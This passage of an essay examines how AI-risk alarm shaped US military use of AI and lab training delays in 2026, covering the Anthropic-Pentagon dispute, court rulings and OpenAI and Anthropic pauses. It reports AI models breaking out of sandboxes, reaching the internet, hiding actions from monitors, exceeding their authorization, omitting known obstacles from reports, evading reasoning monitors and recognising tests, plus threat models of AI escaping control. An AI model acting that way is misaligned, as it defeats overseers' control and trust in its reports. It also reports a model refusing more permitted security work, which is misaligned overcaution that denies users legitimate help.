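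The Commission's proposal shows that officials can use rivalry alone to justify a national project. But two years later, the US government still relies on private labs. The closest it has come to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project. The mission gives scientists AI tools built on the Energy Department's data and supercomputers but doesn't take over any lab.

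Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely more on safety concerns in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor, at the time. They list three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and AI that escapes human control. They think governments should treat AI like nuclear, chemical and biological technology.

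Hendrycks and his co-authors don't recommend a sprint, however. If one state tries to dominate the world with AI, its rivals have reason to sabotage the project, because a superintelligence would threaten them whether or not that state could control it. They could hack a training run or bomb a data centre. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It suggests that states keep the standoff stable by warning each other clearly about how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see something of what happens inside them.

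They would also track advanced chips, guard model weights, and adopt AI-enabled weapons. The first two measures make sense for anyone who fears terrorists or accidents, while the weapons are meant to keep up with other states. Supporters of the backfire view can fairly cite the paper as a case in which a prominent safety campaigner called for military involvement. But the paper gives states a reason not to race, which the Commission's proposal doesn't.

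### Why a race might defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argues that they make racing a mistake. People who favour a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. For a decisive advantage, AI would have to improve suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

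If so, an American project would threaten the survival of China and Russia, and they would have reason to attack before it was finished. A limited attack, with malware or conventional missiles, might seem less dangerous to them than waiting. The United States could escape this risk only if it could hide the project, or if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence meant or thought they could win the race. The project's size would make it very hard to hide. The argument for racing depends on states understanding what superintelligence means. And rivals would expect to win only if the race were close, in which case the United States might lose.

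An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. It would be hardest to control after the sudden leap in capability that made it decisive. Even if its builders kept control, the few people directing it would gain enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, especially if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

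They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. The two labs in the worked example are in the same position when they put the risk of disaster at 50%. If they are right about states, a way to verify that the other side has stopped would help each state more than a faster project.

This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who expects a sudden and decisive advantage. It does little to persuade an official who expects gradual gains, such as better drones and faster intelligence analysis, and wants to stay a year ahead in all of them. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence.

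Their optimism about verification is harder to accept. They think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, partly because the economy wouldn't depend on the project. But by 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were using the same staff and data centres to pursue it and to build products for millions of customers. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre but might struggle to tell which purpose they served.

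### Weaker standards for military AI

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argue that alarm has already done harm by changing what counts as safe. Engineers who build nuclear and defence systems must show that the risk stays below a limit society has accepted. Khlaaf and West say AI labs and safety organisations have substituted vaguer measures of their own, shaped by speculation about extinction and talk of an arms race. They argue that armed forces then adopt models that couldn't meet the older standards, which makes the country less secure.

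The older standards can be demanding. In civil aviation, for example, regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody could show that a language model that helps to choose targets is close to that reliable.

Khlaaf and West blame both race rhetoric and speculative risk, but the case against race rhetoric is stronger. An officer who believes that China is about to deploy a system has an obvious reason to skip tests. Concern about speculative risk has a less direct effect. A lab may test at length whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the army can't learn from those tests whether the model will mistake a tractor for a tank. A long safety report could therefore give buyers false confidence, but it would contain no advice to skip the other tests.

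The clearest order to loosen the rules on military use of AI came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who scorned the alarm about AI risk. On 9 January 2026 he issued a memo with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the memo instructed the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause would let the armed forces use a model for any legal purpose, even one its developer thinks it can't serve safely.

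### How the labs came to work for the armed forces

The best-known early fight over military AI was at Google, where thousands of staff protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. In 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees asked Google to end its military contracts. Google dropped its weapons promise in February 2025. At the time, Hassabis, who had made Google agree in 2014 to keep DeepMind's work away from the military, wrote with a colleague that democracies should lead in AI amid a global competition for it.

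OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and that December it announced a partnership with the weapons company Anduril to defend against drones. Meta allowed American defence agencies to use its Llama models in November 2024. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

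Anthropic willingly supplied American defence and intelligence agencies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that these agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that Anthropic obtained a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

The direct payments were too small to explain much of this. If the Pentagon had spent the full $200 million evenly over the agreement's two years, it would have paid Anthropic $100 million a year, about 0.3% of the company's annualized revenue in early 2026. A lab might still want the contract to win other government work, impress commercial customers, or gain political allies in Washington.

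Rivalry probably mattered more for Anthropic. In October 2024 Amodei called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Katzke and Futerman cite as the kind of statement that would worry China and Russia. Amodei took the dangers of AI seriously and thought one of the worst was a dictatorship having the best AI. That fear gave a safety-minded company a reason to arm its own side. This is some of the clearest evidence for the backfire view, although companies that worried much less about AI, such as Meta, also agreed to military work.

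### The dispute over Claude

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei exchanged drafts for three months with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. Someone could make both arguments without believing that AI might wipe out humanity.

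The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reported. If that is true, the two restrictions would have constrained it little. The Pentagon objected to a private company having any say. Thayer (2026) defended this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor who "reserves control over lawful military uses" creates uncertainty in operations.

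Anthropic had less control than this implies. The restrictions existed only in a contract, and the company could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor switch it off. But Michael also said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon could call them for permission to make an exception. No commander would want to call for permission in the middle of an operation.

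On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a possible saboteur or as essential to national security.

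Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

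### What the courts decided

In August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. The Pentagon's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, who complained, among other things, that Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing the memo, he emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said "I think we are very close here."

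On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the government's treatment of the company. They thought the government had acted because the contract talks failed. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, doesn't require hostile intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

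The majority had used an argument from people who worry about AI safety. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said a model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude away from autonomous weapons, but the judges treated it as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic. By that reasoning the Pentagon could exclude any AI company, since Judge Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

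The second designation stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former security officials supported the request a week later, and the government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

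Michael hasn't softened his position. The day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it wouldn't let the military use Claude for managing battles or developing weapons (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks). The restrictions he described go beyond the two in the California court's account of the undisputed facts, so they may be rules that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

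### What the dispute says about alarm

The disagreement between the two courts matters for the backfire view. If Judge Lin is right, the government acted against Anthropic because of its public criticism. If the appeals court is right, Anthropic could have been treated the same way even if it had kept quiet, because it would still have refused the contract. Either way, the company's caution caused the clash. But the officials who threatened to take control of its technology were motivated by its usefulness and their resentment of the limits, rather than by fear of AI.

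Anthropic, the lab best known for its warnings, lost its military contracts, which is nearly the opposite of what the simplest version of the backfire argument predicts. The company's restrictions were a way of resisting one kind of militarisation, but they probably didn't prevent the Pentagon from doing much, since it could turn to OpenAI and others. According to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker, the Pentagon even kept using Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

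Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business (Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). The former officials warned that other developers would learn to avoid safeguards. No company could promise safe products, they wrote, "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Small companies that depend on government work seem likely to avoid such safeguards, but a company with Anthropic's revenue can afford to keep them. Anthropic's shares still sold for more than the offer price on their first day.

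Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They opposed the government openly while their employers competed for the same contracts. But as far as anyone can tell, they didn't stop either company from supplying the military.

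### Civilian oversight and military direction

Supporters of the backfire view often mistakenly count any government power over a lab as a step towards militarisation. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers of very large models report their safety tests to the Commerce Department, a civilian agency. Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office. In 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same law to remove safety limits from a model. Both are state control, but Biden's reporting requirement would have made it easier to catch careless labs, while Hegseth's use of the law would have overridden a developer's safety precautions.

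Screening before release can serve either purpose. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, also part of the Commerce Department, test their new models. That November the institute set up a task force on national security risks that included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The Trump administration kept the institute, but in 2025 it removed "Safety" from the name and directed the institute to focus on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign AI.

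Intelligence agencies have sought a greater role in evaluating advanced models because of the risks to cybersecurity and national security, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*, which cites the Washington Post. These agencies have expertise that civilian testers lack, and they can compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers are doing. But a test that shows whether a model can break into computers also shows whether it would make a good weapon, and an agency that conducts espionage might prefer to keep the second result secret.

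Warning government agencies about an AI model can quickly make them want to use it, as happened with Claude Mythos. Before giving anyone outside the company access to the model, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on its capabilities. The California court's order cites news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun using it by about mid-April, less than two months after Trump told every agency to drop Anthropic. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix weaknesses in software.

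But the warning may not have been necessary to get the NSA's attention. The agency would surely have noticed Mythos if Anthropic had instead advertised its skill at finding bugs when releasing it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety agreement. The companies promised strong internal controls, teams to monitor what their models can do, outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the monitoring. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but no law enforces it.

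In early December the companies met administration officials to plan the next steps. They agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and the White House said they wanted the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The article adds that Trump doesn't share the fear that AI might escape control, and says nobody can hold back its development.

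Alarm probably produced the accord. The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's first essay on pacing and a few days after OpenAI had paused training, and it deals with dangers that a company interested only in sales would rather not discuss. But it gives the government almost no new power and the armed forces none. Its auditors and committee are a mild form of civilian oversight that the companies still largely control, and it hasn't required any company to delay a model.

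### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most of their documents. Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI. It will consult AI developers, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the companies that run critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

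Jay Clayton, who oversees America's intelligence agencies, leads the Force. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Hegseth are members, while David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice are outside participants. The officials who blacklisted Anthropic over its limits on military use sit on the body that will recommend how the government should handle AI risk.

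The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period began when he announced the Force. The report's subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models, the possible harm from too much regulation, and risks to banks, power grids, farming and water supplies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the Force's charter also proposes to examine whether the law should require labs to report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a reporting requirement would address undisclosed incidents.

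Clayton justified the Force mainly by rivalry. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, in remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He argued that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that coming first would help the government deal with them. Like Aschenbrenner, he treated fear of the technology as another reason to hurry. Public alarm may explain why Trump created the Force that autumn, but not why he put an intelligence chief in charge or told him to keep America ahead.

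So far the Force is a committee with a deadline. It has no power to stop a training run, which counts against the view that it will bring the labs under military command. Officials said it would let industry take the lead in managing risk and would look for ways to strengthen the government's response under existing law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

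The Justice Department has since formed a separate task force to coordinate its own cases. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's targets as foreign governments, criminal organisations, and people or companies that use AI for fraud and other crimes. This is ordinary law enforcement that would make sense even if nobody expected AI to cause a catastrophe.

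### Calls for public ownership

Public ownership would give the government far more control than any of these bodies has. Spencer Ackerman argues for it partly out of alarm about AI and partly because he distrusts oligarchs. Someone who thought AI was only as powerful as the oil industry might support public ownership out of that distrust alone.

Senator Sanders's proposal for a 50% stake and Trump's hints about government shares have more to do with money than with alarm. The Trump administration has already bought into companies that cause no public alarm. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and in August the government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It wanted secure supplies and a share of the profits. The administration might well take a stake in an AI lab even if the lab's founders had never warned about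 AI's risks.

Public ownership also wouldn't determine whether a lab served civilian or military ends. A government could put the lab under a civilian board, publish its research and forbid its use in weapons, or it could hand the lab to the Pentagon. Even a lab under civilian control could do military work. After the Second World War, Congress transferred America's nuclear programme from the army to a civilian commission, which then built thousands of bombs.

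The dispute over Claude gives people who fear military AI a practical reason to be wary of public ownership. Anthropic could refuse Hegseth because the government did not own it, and it could then take him to court. A government that owned the company could have replaced Amodei with someone who agreed to all lawful uses. People who want to nationalise the labs for safety would need a law limiting how the government may use them, and would have to trust later governments not to repeal it.

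## Whether concern delays training and release

The White House accord hasn't forced any company to delay a model, so almost all the evidence on delays comes from labs' own decisions. The labs usually supply the dates and the reasons, which makes it hard to tell how much they gave up by delaying.

### Two delays before the chatbot boom

Before ChatGPT, Google held back its chatbot LaMDA partly to protect its business. *Core Views on AI Safety* says Anthropic didn't sell the first Claude because it didn't want to speed up the field by showing what the newest models could do. That reason is closer than Google's to what the restraint view predicts.

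Anthropic's concern probably did delay the boom, which might have started four or five months earlier if the company had put Claude on sale in the summer of 2022. But the delay lasted only until OpenAI released ChatGPT. After that, holding Claude back served little purpose, and Google risked losing business by staying cautious. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, and Google opened Bard to the public the same month.

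### Ten delays

The table lists these two cases and eight from 2026.

| What the lab held back | When | Stated reason | Known cost | Rivals meanwhile | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: wide release of LaMDA | 2021 to March 2023 | Unreliable answers | The lead in chatbots | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | The dates, but not the motive |
| Anthropic: first Claude | Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Safety research, and not speeding up the field | The chance to be first | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Not at the time |
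| Anthropic: Mythos-class models | February to June 2026 | Skill at attacking software | Much of a lead of several months, by its own account | Meta launched Muse Spark | Only the release date |
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning | Two weeks in August; largest run on hold until 28 August | Hugging Face attack | Unknown | Anthropic also paused some training | No |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks in summer | Alignment and security | Unknown | OpenAI also paused some training | No |
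| OpenAI: training and internal use of its best models | 20 September to 1 October | A model reached the internet | A "real" disadvantage, by its own account | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | No |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October; a successor came out on 17 November | The model exceeded its authority | Some weeks of sales | Google and Anthropic released new models | Yes, that it never appeared |
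| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | November to January, at least six weeks | Theft of weights, and alignment | Unknown until the model is due | OpenAI and Google released new models | Only through its share prospectus |
| Anthropic: general release of its newest models | From autumn, with no end date | Weak detection of misuse | Some revenue | OpenAI and Google released new models | Only that they haven't appeared |
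| Anthropic: use of new models to build successors | 14 days for each model, announced 30 November | Time to study the model | Probably small | Too early to say | No |

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the first pause. After the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

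OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test, based on the attack, that checks whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. That would be a big improvement, but OpenAI designed the test and published the result in an advertisement. Seventeen days later, one of its research models exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet.

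OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company explains in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it cut its research systems off from the internet and had its strongest models try to break out. The models escaped from isolated environments, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate when they were supposed to be separate.

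OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it restarted training on 1 October. One of the flaws it found was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software uses, so other companies benefited too. This is good evidence that even a short pause can improve safety. But OpenAI's standard for restarting was fairly modest. It said its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

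People outside OpenAI could not easily tell when the pause ended. The company announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, and until then people may have thought its most advanced training was still on hold. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a review they had done earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

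The September pause also didn't stop OpenAI from launching products. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September, two days after the escape and minutes after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but news came out on 28 September that it had shelved the model. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI never released it and instead launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited about two to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released 6.1.

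The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor on the market. In one of OpenAI's own tests, on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, it ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. It is also the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems.

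Before using the model more widely inside the company, OpenAI tested its behaviour, isolated its research environments better, and built a system called Control Room that can monitor and stop the models' tasks. It also made the public version refuse more cybersecurity requests, which is a real sacrifice because it makes the product worse for some paying customers. OpenAI admits that this change makes the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

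It is less clear that OpenAI fixed what was wrong with 6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that 6.2 performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI made the comparison with GPT-6 Astra, so 6.2 may still be more honest than 6.1 was. But OpenAI had shelved 6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, and seven weeks later it released a model that was worse at this than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

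GPT-6.2 Astra was also better, in some tests, at evading people who monitor its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If a model can tell that it is being tested, good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave afterwards. A lab that keeps delaying until its tests look reassuring may therefore end up with a model that is better at passing tests but no safer.

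People can cite this case in support of either the restraint view or the competition-first view. OpenAI cancelled a flagship model because of how the model behaved, and lost sales as a result while it was trying to raise money. It then released a more powerful model with a similar fault, two days before its main rival's shares began trading.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's longest delay of 2026 came before either of OpenAI's pauses. In a post on X in October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic released a version for the general public, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June. Tech Trenches points out that the four-month delay got a defensive post months later, while the six-week delay announced on 30 November got an essay, a legislative programme and headlines.

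Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

Amodei says in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research is continuing and will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. If this work recovered a third of the time, for example, a six-week delay would in effect be four weeks. That is plausible because labs learn a lot from small models before they train a large one.

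Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring, mostly from the teams that do pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). More than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, are following. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that the company has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The transfers may slow Anthropic more than the new start date does, because teams that have lost their leaders stay weaker after January.

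Two other delays affect finished models. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they didn't meet its standards, and limited internal use of one model while testing continued. The company wants to get better at detecting misuse before it releases the postponed models. But it had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the essay, so it still had new products to sell.

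Critics doubt that the training delay was a sacrifice. Freedom Bunker reproduces a complaint from X that Anthropic missed its schedule and called this restraint. The share prospectus makes that less likely, because it presented the delay as a choice made for security. But a company can choose to delay a run that was already going badly, and no outsider saw the original date or will see when training starts.

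Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't settle the question either, because the delay had been public for a month.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable. Amodei compares a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it keeps AI-assisted research from speeding itself up too fast. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

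Waiting delays research by less than the full length of the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes their work 10% faster than the old one does, a 14-day wait sets research back a little over one day, and a 90-day wait sets it back about eight. If the new model doubled their speed, the same waits would set research back 7 and 45 days. So the rule would have little effect on ordinary progress but a large effect if AI began improving itself very fast, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it down.

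At 14 days, though, the rule mainly gives people time to study a new model. Safety work is also exempt, and Anthropic judges what counts as safety work. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could make it both safer and more capable. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay doesn't provide for anyone to check the 14 days or to log which projects used the new model.

### What prompted the delays

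OpenAI paused training twice because of accidents, both times after its own agents broke out. Accidents probably also led Anthropic to pause its riskier training environments, which it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Amodei admitted in September that Anthropic had had incidents similar to OpenAI's but less serious, and that they happened partly because it had failed to filter out broken training environments, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

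But an accident doesn't always lead to a pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from four companies. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, during a test of its hacking skills. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Twelve days later, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. As far as is publicly known, Google didn't pause any training over the break-ins.

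Google's accident was much smaller than the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Google may also have made changes without announcing them. Still, the contrast suggests that an accident has more effect when the public knows about it, or when people in the lab already fear something worse.

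Staff had the clearest influence on GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised, though the researchers also had supporting test results. An employee who can show that a model exceeds its authority is in a much stronger position than one who only predicts that a future model will.

Anthropic delayed Mythos and its next training run because of forecasts of danger. Amodei says neither an incident nor credible concern about one prompted the training delay. These two cases best support the view that concern leads to restraint, because the company acted before its model had done any harm, but they are also the cases where outsiders rely most on the company's own account.

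Public concern is the hardest cause of delay to identify. No leading lab paused when thousands of people signed the March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. By the autumn of 2026 the public was far more worried. Some time before 26 October, after weeks of bad publicity over Coxon's resignation, Anthropic decided to delay its training run. The publicity may have made the decision easier, but Anthropic also had a commercial reason to protect the weights.

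### When the schedule won

Public concern hasn't always led developers to spend more time on safety testing. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests for a later model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet its launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days to assess new models, after previously giving them months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

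Automation probably makes some tests faster, since a program can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model overnight. It helps less with finding problems that nobody has thought to test for, which took human testers months with GPT-4. A lab mainly worried about safety could have used the time saved to run more tests.

Labs also account for competitors' behavior in their safety frameworks, the documents in which they promise stronger precautions for more dangerous models. Anthropic wrote in its October 2024 policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk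 system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning is the same as in the worked example, where the shared risk no longer affects a lab's decision once its rival is racing. If criminals can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by refusing to provide them. But this reasoning holds only if the two models are equally dangerous and equally easy to obtain. It also doesn't apply well to a model that might escape its developer's control, because a second such model adds to the chance of disaster.

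Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

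This is some of the best evidence for the competition-first view, because the lab best known for its caution removed the rule that could have hurt it most. Anthropic's defenders can argue that a careful lab that stops alone only lets less careful labs take the lead. They may be right, but the founders could have made the same argument in 2023, when they wrote the promise. The argument was more persuasive by 2026 partly because Anthropic had more to lose by keeping the promise.

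In June, Anthropic supported slowing down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches called a pledge it would never have to keep. By autumn, within a year of dropping a binding promise to pause, it was delaying a training run without any such condition. The binding promise was more useful to outsiders than the voluntary delay in one respect, because they could know in advance what should make the company stop.

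Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. According to thezvi, Amodei does not explain why he thinks the company would find this out in time, or would then stop. A lab whose revenue depends on its newest models has a strong incentive to keep believing that the next one will be safe.

### Comparing the delays with the labs' leads

Mathur reports that Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because the leading American labs are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of an American lab's lead over its closest rival. It is 12% to 23% of the lead over China. OpenAI's 11 days are about an eighth of a three-month lead. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, which is longer than that lead.

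A lab that delays a model on its own can slow the field by no more than its lead over the runner-up. If the leading lab is three months ahead and waits six weeks, the world gets the more capable model six weeks later. If the lab is only one month ahead, the world waits only one extra month, because the runner-up gets there first. The last two weeks of the delay put the lab behind without slowing anyone else. A lab that is already behind can delay indefinitely without making the best model arrive any later.

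### Whether progress slowed in 2026

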